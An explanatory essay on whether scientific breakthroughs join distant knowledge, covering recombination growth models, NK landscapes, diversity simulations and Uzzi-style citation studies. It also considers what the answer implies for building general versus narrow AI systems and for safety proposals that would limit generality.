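# Recombination of distant knowledge in scientific breakthroughs

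## The claim that breakthroughs join distant knowledge, and what it implies for AI

Recombination means making something new by joining existing ideas, methods or components. Many economists and sociologists of science regard it as the ordinary way in which discovery and invention happen. Some also hold that the largest advances come from joining pieces of knowledge that people rarely use together. This stronger claim has become part of a debate about artificial intelligence. If breakthroughs draw on distant fields, an AI system may need to be competent in many fields before it can transform science, and a collection of specialist programs may not be enough.

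Laser physics supplies an example. By the mid-1980s physicists could no longer make short laser pulses more intense, because a stronger pulse would destroy the material that amplified it. Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou, at the University of Rochester, solved this by stretching a pulse out in time, which lowered its peak power, then amplifying it safely and squeezing it short again. The Nobel Prize's *Tools made of light* (2018) recounts that a popular science article about radar and its long radio waves inspired them. Applying the idea to light took a few years. The 2.5 km optical fibre meant to stretch the pulse had a break in it, so they used 1.4 km, and they had trouble matching the stretcher to the compressor. They published in December 1985. The technique became standard for high-intensity lasers, and eye surgeons came to rely on it. Strickland and Mourou shared half of the 2018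 Nobel Prize in Physics.

### Distance, and the step of noticing

The economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation as "new combinations" in the early twentieth century. Later writers added the idea of distance between the things combined. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) represents existing ideas as points in a network and assigns each pair a number for how dissimilar the two ideas are. Knowledge distance here means how rarely people use two pieces of knowledge together, or how far apart their fields are on some stated measure. Researchers have measured it from patent citations, text similarity and the journals that papers cite together.

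"Interdisciplinary" and "distant" are different properties of a combination, so a study that measures one may not support a claim about the other. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) scored pairs of journals by whether papers cite them together more or less often than chance predicts. In the 1990s, only 40.1% of the pairs that crossed a disciplinary boundary were cited together less often than chance predicts. The rest were cited together at least as often as chance predicts.

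Somebody also has to notice that knowledge from one field bears on a problem in another. This linking step is distinct from having the knowledge and from making the borrowed idea work, which took far longer in the laser case. The person who makes the link need not be one of the people who do the work. In the 1990s a group from the Space Telescope Science Institute, Johns Hopkins University and a cancer centre at Georgetown University tried to find early signs of breast cancer in mammograms using image-processing methods from astronomy. According to Physics Today's *Astronomical Image Processing May Improve Breast Cancer Diagnostics* (1995), the catalyst for the project was Benjamin Snavely, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, whose division then gave the group $50,000. The medical benefit was still only a hope, but the case shows an administrator bringing two sets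 of specialists together.

Having the relevant knowledge also does not guarantee that a person or an AI will connect it. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models that had memorised almost all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery, when a moderately intelligent person with the same memory would surely have spotted a few. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) reported that he had received no good answers. OpenAI (2026) has since announced such a discovery, in which a general-purpose model used tools from algebraic number theory to disprove a well-known conjecture in plane geometry. The distinction between having knowledge and connecting it still stands, since for some years these models had the knowledge needed for many possible connections and made none that anyone could point to.

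A domain tool is an AI system competent in only one field or task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A general model is a single AI system competent across many fields.

### The argument for general AI

One can set out the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Breakthroughs often join distant knowledge.
2. Making the join requires one mind or system that holds both sides.
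3. So a world with only domain tools would forgo much of the benefit that AI could bring to science.

The best-known support for premise 1 comes from Uzzi and colleagues' analysis of 17.9 million papers, which defined hits as papers in the top 5% by citations. Among papers whose references were mostly very conventional but included some unusual pairs of journals, 9.11% were hits, nearly double the background rate of 5%. Papers with unusual pairs but without the conventional base did little better than average, at 5.33%. On these figures, a small amount of distant knowledge is associated with success when the rest of the work is thoroughly familiar, which is a more modest claim than that breakthroughs come from combining distant knowledge.

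The clearest defence of Premise 2 is *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026), an essay by Shirley Ho, an astrophysicist who founded the research collaboration Polymathic AI. Ho argues that specialised models have left science in silos, whereas natural phenomena span disciplines. Understanding a planet, for example, requires orbital mechanics, atmospheric chemistry and the physics of radiation. She wants one model with a shared representation, a single internal encoding for material from several fields, and considers such a model "epistemologically necessary". Data from plasma experiments on the ground could then improve an account of events in space.

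Ho's evidence is more limited than that phrase suggests. In small and some medium-sized tests, a model of fluids performed better on aerodynamics or astrophysics after training on biological fluids or ocean simulations. Breadth helped, but all these cases involve fluids, and they don't show that breadth is necessary. Ho concedes that the field has no rigorous way to measure how much knowledge passes from one discipline to another inside a model. The OpenAI result also gives only limited support for premise 2. It proves that a single broad system can connect distant knowledge, but leaves open whether several narrower systems, or a geometer with a good search engine, could have made the same connection.

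The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. Even if a join requires one mind with both sides in it, that mind could be human. A laser physicist who has read about radar could make the join, using any number of domain tools. The argument also needs the claim that people can no longer cover enough ground to find the joins that matter. This is plausible. As early as 2013, Uzzi and colleagues put the flow of new articles at more than 1.4 million a year across 251 fields. Google DeepMind (2026), introducing a system that generates scientific hypotheses, described the search for such ideas as a significant bottleneck for progress. But the claim is empirical, and anyone who relies on the argument has to defend it separately.

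The conclusion also presumes that scientists and firms with a general model would use it to combine distant ideas, but they may gain more from using it in other ways. In a theoretical economic model by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine will be. Distant combinations succeed less often but earn more when they succeed, and AI helps most with these. But AI also helps competitors, which shortens the time each innovation earns monopoly profit. Under some conditions, firms go back to combining closer ideas once AI handles a large enough share of research tasks. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite an analysis by Hao and colleagues of papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63%.

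### The rival view

Opponents of premise 2 think domain tools are enough if something else does the linking, such as a person, a search program or simple software that passes results between specialist systems. The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes the first option in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He points out that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because human nuclear physicists already exist and would make good use of better tools. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed a more thoroughly automated version, in which many AI services, each with a bounded task, take the place of a single general agent.

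In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) argues against the ideal of a unified mind. He observes that human expertise is narrow and transfers badly. Neurologists diagnose heart patients poorly, and surgeons who excel at one procedure carry little of that skill to closely related ones. If people count as generally intelligent despite this, he argues, then so might an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules that are only weakly connected and share no representation.

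Kilov's thesis is about what counts as general intelligence, and an archipelago could count and still be poor at discoveries that join distant knowledge. He thinks breakthroughs come from producing many partly blind variations and keeping the few that work, which would make the bridges between islands matter less than the number of attempts. But he accepts that genuine transfer between fields sometimes occurs, and his account of it partly supports the opposing view. To use an analogy, he argues, a person needs enough subject knowledge to recognise what kind of problem she faces and then to apply the borrowed solution correctly. A bridge that carried results between two islands without understanding either could not do this.

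A person or AI that links two distant fields must know something about both, and the disagreement is about how much. Strickland and Mourou needed a great deal of laser physics but only roughly a magazine article's worth of radar. If that is typical, a specialist with a well-chosen reading list can make most distant connections. If such connections instead typically require deep knowledge of both fields, as the geometry proof may have, premise 2 looks much stronger.

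### Why the choice matters for safety

Some proposals for reducing the dangers of advanced AI would restrict developers to narrow systems, or at least to systems that don't combine great breadth with great capability and autonomy, because their proponents think such systems are easier to control. Aguirre, for example, would prohibit systems that combine a high degree of autonomy, generality and capability. He describes powerful but narrow systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as "very controllable". He thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by forgoing the systems he would prohibit, though he admits that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and considers this a real drawback.

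How much the restriction holds back discovery depends on premise 2. If researchers with good tools can connect distant knowledge, the restriction delays some results. If only a single broad system can do so, the restriction prevents a whole class of discoveries, some of them medical, and governments and companies would face growing pressure to abandon it. Conversely, developers who wrongly believed that breadth was necessary would accept the risks of general systems for benefits that tools could have delivered.

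Aguirre's proposal allows more than domain-specific tools. It leaves room for passive question-answering systems with wide knowledge and for general systems that stay at a human level of ability, and either could help link distant fields. He also favours composite systems, in which people monitor many components, none of them close to general intelligence, while the whole is highly general and highly capable. That answers the worry about lost benefits, but a composite system that connects distant fields well has much of the generality that the restriction was meant to avoid. The claim that people can control it therefore has to hold for the whole system, not just its parts.

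### Three questions

Writers on both sides often treat the research on recombination as if it answered a single question. There are at least three.

One question is whether distant combinations are common among breakthroughs. Uzzi and colleagues' hit rates suggest that unusual combinations are at least more common among highly cited papers than among the rest. In *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) used the disruption index instead of citation counts. This score runs from -1 to +1 and is higher when later papers cite a work without also citing the works it built on. Across 41 million papers, those with more atypical combinations tended to be less disruptive. They conclude that distant recombination mostly extends dominant ideas to new topics, and that the papers that displace those ideas tend to come from within the same topic. The premise that breakthroughs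 commonly join distant knowledge may therefore hold for influential work but not for revolutionary work.

It is also unclear whether distant combination causes success. An ambitious or well-funded group might range widely and also produce excellent work, without the one leading to the other. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) found that surprising combinations predict high citation counts in both papers and patents. But they caution that their papers had all passed peer review, which presumably removed many speculative combinations that led nowhere, and they call for experiments to test whether the relationship is causal. This matters for AI policy because a general model that produced more distant combinations would produce more breakthroughs only if such combinations cause them.

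The breadth of knowledge could come from one person, a team, a search tool, or an AI model. It could also come from a market, where the owner of a problem publishes it and someone from another field sends in the answer. Uzzi and colleagues found unusual journal pairs in 49.7% of papers by three or more authors, against 36.1% of single-author papers. Shi and Evans compared broad careers and mixed teams with what they call expeditions, in which researchers from one field publish a solution for the audience of a distant one. Expeditions were the strongest predictor of success in biomedicine, where papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to reach the top 10% by citations.

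That seems to count against premise 2, though a weak form of the premise survives. Even on an expedition, someone must at some point have both the visitor's method and the host field's problem in mind. If "holds both sides" means only this, almost no finding could refute it, and it gives no reason to build a general model. The argument for general AI depends on the strong form, which says that a single system must already have wide competence before the two sides can be joined.

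Citation and patent studies mainly show how common distant combinations are. Natural experiments, in which an outside event brings separate bodies of knowledge into contact, help show whether those combinations cause success. Better evidence on who or what needs to have the broad knowledge comes from contests, historical cases, psychological experiments on analogy, software that links separate literatures, and the record of AI systems.

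## Theories of discovery as recombination, and whether they explain it

The theory of recombination is older than any of the data now cited for it. Schumpeter's "new combinations" were mainly commercial, with an entrepreneur bringing existing resources together to make a new product or open a new market. In 1908, the mathematician Henri Poincaré described something similar in his own thinking. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* recounts that he lay awake one night after drinking black coffee and felt ideas collide "until pairs interlocked". By morning he had established that a certain class of functions exists. But Poincaré thought that combining ideas was easier than choosing among the combinations, which are far too numerous to examine in a lifetime. He saw invention as choice, and believed that most of the useless combinations never reach the inventor's awareness.

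The writer Arthur Koestler introduced the idea of distance in *The Act of Creation* (1964). He used the word "bisociation" for joining two frames of thought that people normally keep apart, as when Archimedes connected the water rising in his bath with the problem of measuring a crown. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist Brian Arthur argued that every technology consists of earlier technologies and can become a component of later ones.

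### More combinations than anyone can test

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman turned these descriptions into a mathematical model. He compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. In the simplest version, a society with A ideas can form A(A−1)/2 pairs. Each new idea can pair with all the earlier ones, so the number of untried pairs grows faster than the number of ideas.

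*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates this with numbers. A hundred ideas give 4,950 pairs. If 1% of them are viable, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 61 more ideas. After several rounds of unremarkable growth, the number of untried pairs jumps from 1.6 million in one round to 153 million in the next. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020 could have paid for only 21 million tests.

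From then on, the number of pairs no longer matters. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) restates the mechanism in a way that shows why. Let H be the number of new pairs that appear in a period and R the research budget, so that each pair receives R/H. The chance that a pair turns into a useful idea is p(R/H), which is zero without spending and rises with it at a diminishing rate. The period then produces H × p(R/H) useful ideas. As H grows, the money for each pair shrinks towards zero, where p is almost a straight line, so p(R/H) is roughly k × R/H for some constant k. Multiplying by H cancels it out and leaves kR. The output of new ideas therefore depends only on the budget and on k, the chance of success that each unit of spending adds when spending is small.

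Weitzman concluded that because potential ideas are abundant, the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn them into usable ones. In Tsur and Zemel's model, society chooses how much to spend on research, and an economy that starts with too little capital eventually stagnates, no matter how many combinations it has left to try.

Steady growth in Weitzman's model also requires the share of viable combinations to hold up over time, and there is no particular reason why it should. The economist Charles Jones assumed instead that combinations vary in quality and that a new one is useful only if it beats the current best. If quality follows a normal distribution centred on zero, an inventor whose current best is at zero needs two attempts on average to improve on it. At a quality of 1, the average is about six, and at 5 it is more than three million. In Jones's model, the number of possible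 combinations grows fast enough to offset this increasing difficulty and keep the economy growing steadily, but only because researchers can sort through them without using any resources. If examining each combination used resources, progress would slow. Poincaré's problem of choosing among combinations is therefore still central, and the model does not explain how anyone solves it.

### What sealed fields would cost

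Dividing science into fields that don't exchange ideas reduces the number of combinations researchers can try. Suppose science contains 2,000 ideas, which form 1,999,000 possible pairs. If the ideas are split into ten isolated fields of 200, each field has 19,900 internal pairs. The ten together have 199,000, about 10% of the original number, and nobody is in a position to try the other 1.8 million.

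The lost pairs can be recovered without one mind that holds all 2,000 ideas. Connecting each of the ten fields to every other takes only 45 links, and each link restores 40,000 pairs of ideas. All 45 together restore every lost pair, and nobody needs to know more than two fields. Pairs are lost only where a link is missing. A link could be a researcher trained in both fields, a collaboration, or a program that carries results from one field to the other.

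Links between specialists work less well for larger combinations. The same 2,000 ideas form about 1.33 billion triples, and 72% of these draw on three different fields. A person who knows only two fields can't see the whole of such a triple. Linked specialists can still build it by joining two ideas and then adding the third, if the intermediate result looks worth keeping. When the first combination is useless on its own, a mind or system that holds all three fields has an advantage.

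Weitzman's result complicates the example further. Suppose researchers can test 10,000 pairs a year. They would need almost twenty years to test the pairs inside the sealed fields, and opening the borders would not let them test more pairs in that time. It would help only if pairs that cross fields succeed more often, or are worth more, than pairs within them. Weitzman's model contains no such difference because it does not include distance between the members of a pair. People often cite the model as evidence that both recombination and distant recombination are important, but it supports only the first claim.

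### Searching a rugged landscape

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model gives structure to the space of combinations. It represents each possible design as a string of N components, each present or absent, and gives it a height based on how well it works. Each component's contribution depends on K other components. When K is zero, the components contribute independently, so a searcher who changes one at a time and keeps every improvement will reach the best design. As K rises, the landscape of heights becomes rugged, with many separate peaks, and a searcher who moves in small steps stops on whichever peak is nearby.

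Suppose an aircraft with a heavy engine and a heavy frame scores 6 out of 10. Making only the engine or only the frame light lowers the score to 3, but making both light raises it to 9. Neither change helps by itself, so step-by-step search stops at 6, and a designer has to change both parts at once to reach 9.

In the NK model, distance is the number of components that change together, so a long jump need not draw on distant knowledge. The engine and the frame, for example, both belong to aircraft design. Long jumps are also risky. On the most rugged landscapes, the height of one design gives no information about the height of its neighbours, so a jump does no better on average than a random draw. Designers therefore benefit from knowing which way to jump. Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson, who applied the model to patents, argued that scientific knowledge can serve inventors as a map when components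 interact strongly. Such a map often comes from deep knowledge of one field.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, connect these landscapes to the growth models. If researchers vary only one component at a time, the number of combinations they can reach grows only in proportion to what they know, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Agrawal et al. suggest that deep learning could let researchers search more of the space, and that this would be especially valuable where the landscape is rugged.

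### Groups of diverse problem solvers

The best-known formal argument that a mixed group can beat a group of experts also concerns the search for a highest point. Lu Hong and Scott Page published it in 2004, as a simulation and a theorem, and summed it up as "diversity trumps ability". The simulation has 2,000 points in a circle, each with a value, and the task is to find the highest. Each of the 6,840 possible "problem solvers" is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. A solver checks the value one step length ahead, moves there if it is higher, and keeps trying its three lengths in turn until none leads to a higher value. Hong and Page found that ten solvers chosen at random did better together than the ten with the best individual records.

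The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, reproduced Hong and Page's simulation but rejected their interpretation of it. She showed that their theorem is false as stated, using a counterexample with four points and three solvers. One extra assumption repairs the theorem, but its conclusion then adds little to its premises. The premises are that every solver working alone sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution, that some other solver can then always make an improvement, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. It follows that a group containing every type of solver always reaches the best solution, while a group of copies of the best solver sometimes fails.

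The proof depends on copies of the same solver. Thompson's illustration has six types of solver. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, while the fifty best solvers out of 10,000 random draws will almost certainly be copies of the same one. The theorem compares these two groups, but no laboratory choosing staff faces anything like that choice.

Thompson also built groups with the highest possible score on a measure of diversity that she attributes to Hong and Page. They did worse than the median random group, and she concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness. That conclusion may go too far. The measure compares two solvers' lists of step lengths position by position, so it rates 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though they contain the same steps. In the samples that Thompson prints, the ten best solvers have ten different step lengths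 among them, while the ten random ones have nineteen of the possible twenty. A group with more step lengths has more ways off a minor peak, which plausibly explains the random group's success. Having more step lengths is a kind of diversity, but the score doesn't measure it.

Whichever reading is right, Hong and Page's model is weak evidence on whether specialists can link distant fields. Its solvers can together reach points that none could reach alone because they all agree on what counts as an improvement, and each can carry on from exactly where another stopped. In real fields, a chemist's result may mean nothing to a geologist until someone has translated it, and the geologist may not be able to tell whether it is progress. How closely real fields meet the model's conditions is an empirical question that the model doesn't address.

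### AI that ranks the candidates

In a series of papers by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, AI helps researchers choose which combinations of ideas to try. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* models each researcher as having access to a fraction of all knowledge, and that fraction shrinks as knowledge grows. Someone with access to n ideas can form 2ⁿ combinations, so ten ideas give 1,024. Two researchers with ten ideas each and none in common can form 2,048 combinations separately, or 1,048,576 if they pool their ideas.

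Pooling knowledge leads to more discoveries only if the team can search the larger space. At the lower limit of search ability in the model, two merged teams make as many discoveries as they would have made apart. Above that limit they make more, and AI raises the ability to search. Agrawal and colleagues allow for overlap in what team members know and for the difficulty of forming teams, but they assume that a team can search its pooled ideas as well as a lone researcher can search their own. Advocates of general AI reject that assumption, so the model can't settle their dispute with advocates of linked specialists.

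Even a machine cannot test every combination of ideas. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* calculates that 266 ideas form about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, so any useful system has to skip nearly all of them. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model how it might do so. A predictive model ranks the candidates by their estimated probability of success. The researcher tests them in that order and stops at the first success, or when the next candidate's expected payoff no longer covers the cost of a test.

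Suppose a success is worth 100 and a test costs 10, so any candidate with at least a 10% chance is worth testing. A weak predictive model might give its top three candidates chances of 20%, 15% and 10%, and everything else less. Testing in that order until one succeeds, the researcher has a 39% chance of success, runs about 2.5 tests on average, and makes an expected profit of 14. If a better model puts the top three at 50%, 30% and 10%, the chance of success rises to 69%, the average number of tests falls to about 1.9, and the expected profit rises to 50. Better ranking thus makes discovery both more likely and cheaper. It also increases the loss from slow testing, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that much of the gain may not appear without investment in testing capacity, a laboratory case of Weitzman's limit.

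They restrict this model to narrow AI that searches a fixed list of designs, such as molecules or protein sequences. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) later explain, in *AI in Science*, why that restriction matters. They divide research into generating a question, finding an idea, producing designs and testing them, and treat overall productivity as the product of all four, so a very weak stage holds back the rest. In a drug search, the idea stage combines existing knowledge to decide which family of molecules might bind to a protein, and the design stage proposes particular molecules within that family. AlphaFold helps with design, where data are plentiful and the aim is clear. A tool built for one field can do well at this stage without drawing on knowledge from others.

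Joining distant fields belongs mostly to the idea stage, because it changes which list someone should search. Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will stay indispensable at that stage for now, but OpenAI's geometry result has already weakened that assumption. Their division between finding ideas and ranking designs still clarifies the disagreement about general AI, because success at ranking designs is poor evidence of the ability to find the idea that makes those designs worth considering.

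### Whether any discovery could count against the theory

All these models assume that discoveries are combinations. Critics object that people can describe any discovery that way in hindsight, just as they can describe any novel as a combination of letters or any molecule as a combination of atoms. A theory that fits every possible discovery explains very little, because no discovery could count as evidence against it.

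If defenders of recombination may choose the components after seeing a discovery, they will always find two things that it joined, and no case could count against them. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundation for the modern computer, illustrates the problem. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), which argues that breakthroughs typically displace dominant ideas, examined the paper's seven references and found work by Gödel, Church, Kleene and Hilbert and a textbook on real functions, all of it mainstream mathematics and logic. It notes that Turing's paper would appear conventional by the journal-pair measure that Uzzi and colleagues devised. A defender can still fairly describe Turing as having joined logic to the idea of a machine.

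The theory also explains why search takes so much effort much better than it explains why a particular search succeeds, and it is little help in predicting which combinations will work. Edison tried thousands of materials before he found a filament for his light bulb. Weitzman's model accounts for the length of such a search, but it would assign every material the same odds. In the NK model, someone has to supply the heights of the landscape, and Agrawal and colleagues take the predicted probabilities as given. In each case, the information needed to identify the successful combination comes from outside the theory, usually from knowledge of the particular materials, proteins or equations involved.

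Some discoveries also seem to need more than a combination of existing ideas, possibly a new component. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, measured how often new components appear in patented anti-allergic drugs by breaking each molecule into functional groups, the standard chemical units that govern its properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs combined known groups in new ways, and 13% introduced a group that no earlier drug in the data had contained. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups drew, on average, a stronger stock market response and more citations from later patents. More than half of the recombinations used at least one group that another firm had pioneered and that was new to the firm using it.

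Discoveries can also begin with an unexpected observation. In a study by Ludwig and Mullainathan that Agrawal and colleagues describe, a machine-learning system found that defendants' appearance in their mug shots predicted whether judges would release them before trial. To find out what the system had picked up, the researchers had it alter the photographs to make release more likely, and asked people to name the difference. They named how well groomed the defendants were and how full their faces were. A person looking through the photographs would probably have missed the second pattern. The hypothesis came from data rather than from combining two literatures, although the method brought machine learning into the study of courts.

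In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules, as when a chemist works out further compounds of a known type. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can think of things they couldn't before. One of her examples of this third kind is August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, at a time when chemists took such molecules to be open chains. Weitzman's model describes combinational creativity, and an AI that ranks molecules from a fixed list does exploratory work. Neither covers the rejection of an assumption that determined which possibilities were considered. The boundaries are not sharp, since a thinker may reject an assumption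 because of an idea borrowed from another field, but a theory of combination alone doesn't explain how people come to see that a rule is wrong.

Kauffman himself came to think that landscape models have a related flaw. With Teppo Felin, Roger Koppl and Giuseppe Longo, he argued in *Economic Opportunity and Evolution* (2014) that a landscape requires a complete list of possibilities in advance, and that no such list exists for inventions. Nobody can list every use of a screwdriver, because some depend on objects and purposes that don't exist yet. This is a serious problem for treating invention as search through a known space, though less so in drug design, where chemists can specify the space reasonably well. Kauffman and Koppl still used recombination in a model they published with two colleagues in 2019, in which people tinker at random with the artefacts around them and occasionally notice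 that a combination is useful. The model needs no list of uses, only some probability that a combination produces something new, and it too shows a long period of slow growth followed by very rapid growth.

The best reply to the charge that recombination merely redescribes discoveries is to define the components, and the distances between them, before looking at which discoveries succeeded. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) observe that without countable units, combination remains "more a metaphor than a model". They used the codes that the US Patent Office assigns to the technologies in each invention. Of the patents granted between 1790 and 2010, 77% had at least two codes. About 60% of new patents introduced a combination of codes that had not appeared before, and the rest reused an existing one. These figures could have come out differently,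 as a testable claim requires. The codes still involve some hindsight, because examiners reclassify older patents whenever they create a new code. Teng's functional groups are less exposed to hindsight because they are standard chemical units that software can identify in any molecule.

Neither study measures how far apart the components are. With such a measure, the claim that breakthroughs join distant knowledge would fail if breakthroughs combined knowledge no more distant than ordinary work from the same field and period does. The causal version would fail if opening communication between two separate fields did not change the rate of discovery in either. The claim that passes such tests is narrower than the one Schumpeter or Koestler had in mind, and its truth may depend on the measure. The idea of a machine did not appear in Turing's references, so a measure based on cited journals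 would count his paper as evidence against distant combination, whether or not that idea made the paper possible.

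## Citation studies of unusual combinations in scientific papers

A measure based on cited journals can miss ideas like Turing's, but a computer can apply it the same way to millions of papers, regardless of how influential they became. Uzzi and colleagues analyzed 17.9 million articles this way, all from 1950 to 2000 in the Web of Science, a citation database. They used its 15,613 journals to represent areas of knowledge and measured how unusual each paper's combination of cited journals was.

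### How the score works

Uzzi and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a 1980 chemistry paper on making five compounds found in cannabis. The paper cited eleven journal articles, which form 55 pairs. The researchers replaced each article in these pairs with its journal. Three of the articles came from *Tetrahedron* and two from *Experientia*, so six of the pairs joined those two journals. They repeated the count for every paper from 1980 and found a total of 454 pairs joining *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia*.

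That total is hard to interpret alone, because authors cite some journals far more than others. To find out what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the citations. Their program repeatedly took two citations and swapped the articles they pointed to, provided that the citing papers shared a publication year and the cited articles did too. Every paper kept the same number of references and received the same number of citations in the same years, but chemists no longer tended to cite chemistry. They made ten shuffled copies of the network, each with 302 million citations, and counted the journal pairs in each. The score for a pair is:

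z = (observed count − average count in the shuffled copies) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

*Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* averaged 256 joint citations in the shuffled copies, fewer than their actual count, so their z is 21.55. *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* scored −17.67, so authors cited them together less often than chance predicts. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* had 469 joint citations, slightly more than *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia*, but the pair is unusual because authors cite both journals so often that chance would have produced 3,147.

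Each paper now has a list of z scores, one for every pair of its references. The median describes the paper's core, which Uzzi and colleagues call highly conventional if the median is in the upper half for all papers. They call the paper's tail novel if the 10th percentile, the score below which a tenth of its pairs fall, is below zero. Papers in the lower half by median are less conventional only by comparison, since most of them also mainly cite journals that other authors often cite together. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median above 99.5, and only 2.67% had one below zero.

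Most interdisciplinary pairs are not atypical. *Human Genetics* and *Nucleic Acids Research* belong to different disciplines in the database, yet the pair scores 3,386, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* with *Brain Research* scores −121. Unusual pairs also don't always join distant subjects. *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a paper on tropical cyclones that cites articles from *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review*. That pair scores −24.55, although the cited articles from both journals are about Pacific cyclones.

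### What "twice as likely" means

In the best-known result, Uzzi and colleagues describe papers with both a conventional core and an unusual tail (mixed papers below) as "twice as likely" to be highly cited. The table covers papers from 1990 to 2000, and hits are again the top 5% by citations over eight years. The last column estimates how many of the hits come from each group by multiplying the group's share of papers by its hit rate.

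| Core | Tail | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Unusual | 6.7% | 9.11 | 12% |
| Conventional | Not unusual | 44% | 5.82 | 51% |
| Less conventional | Unusual | 26% | 5.33 | 28% |
| Less conventional | Not unusual | 23% | 2.05 | 9% |

The published article lists the shares only by the colours of bars in a chart. The supplement identifies the green bar, at 6.7%, as the mixed papers and also identifies the red and orange bars, which leaves blue for papers with only a conventional core. This reading fits the definitions, since the two groups with conventional cores add up to 50.7% of papers, close to the required half, and the four groups together produce 5.03 hits per 100 papers, close to the required 5. However, the shares imply that 32.7% of papers had unusual tails, while the article elsewhere gives 40.7% for the 1990s, so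 the last column is approximate.

"Twice as likely" is rounded up from 1.8 and compares mixed papers with the average for all papers. For a scientist whose work already has a conventional core, the more useful comparison is with conventional papers that lack an unusual tail. Mixed papers are 1.6 times as likely as these to be hits, a gain of about 3.3 hits per 100 papers, though about 91 in 100 mixed papers are not hits.

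Only about one hit in eight is a mixed paper, while half of all hits have a conventional core and no unusual tail. About 40% of hits have an unusual tail, compared with about a third of papers in general. If hits are breakthroughs, then breakthroughs often contain unusual combinations, but only somewhat more often than ordinary work does.

An unusual tail goes with about 3.3 more hits per 100 papers, whether or not the core is conventional. A conventional core goes with a larger increase, about 3.8, whether or not the tail is unusual. Papers with both do best because they have both advantages, but the hit rates don't show that the two reinforce each other.

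Uzzi and colleagues found a similar result in a finer analysis, which divided papers into eleven equal groups by conventionality and estimated hit rates separately for single authors, pairs and larger teams, adjusting for field. Papers with unusual tails had higher hit rates in every group. But hit rates also rose with the conventionality of a paper's core up to the 85th to 95th percentile, and fell only beyond that. The most successful papers were therefore more like Strickland and Mourou's use of radar than an equal combination of two remote fields.

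### Repeating the study

Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) carried out the largest recent repetition in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, applying the method to 38 million papers from 1950 to 2019 in a different database, the Microsoft Academic Graph. For the 1990s, they found almost the same shares of papers in the four groups as the original study, and mixed papers again had the highest hit rate. But that rate was lower, at 7.85 per 100, which would mean that mixed papers account for about one hit in ten. Mixed papers had the highest rate in all six decades for which enough citations had accumulated, though it fell from 9.08 in the 1960s to 7.37 in the 2000s. Ke and colleagues suggest that links to a field's established classics may now matter more for getting cited.

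This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on one company's database. It is weaker evidence about what the pattern means, because the new study applied the same formula to much of the same literature. Other studies still use the formula. *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026), for example, takes scores from a public dataset and counts a paper as novel if its 10th-percentile score is below zero.

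Differences between fields explain some of the variation. Ke and colleagues found that China published 8.7% of the world's papers between 1990 and 2019 but 11.4% of the mixed ones, and they trace the excess to materials science, chemistry and computer science. Brazil published slightly more than its share of papers with unusual tails, but only 73% of its expected share of mixed papers. The threshold for a conventional core is the same for all of science, and papers in some fields pass it much more easily than papers in others. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, half of papers in physics and economics have median scores above 145, compared with 36 in geography.

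In a comparison across all of science, differences between fields could therefore look like an effect of combination. Uzzi and colleagues checked for this by ranking the four groups within each of 243 subfields. Mixed papers had the highest hit rate in 64.4% of subfields and the lowest in 10.1%, so the pattern is common but has many exceptions. Mukherjee and colleagues consider geography an exception, largely because its hit papers have fewer citations than hit papers in physics and economics. That comparison doesn't show whether mixed papers do better than others within geography.

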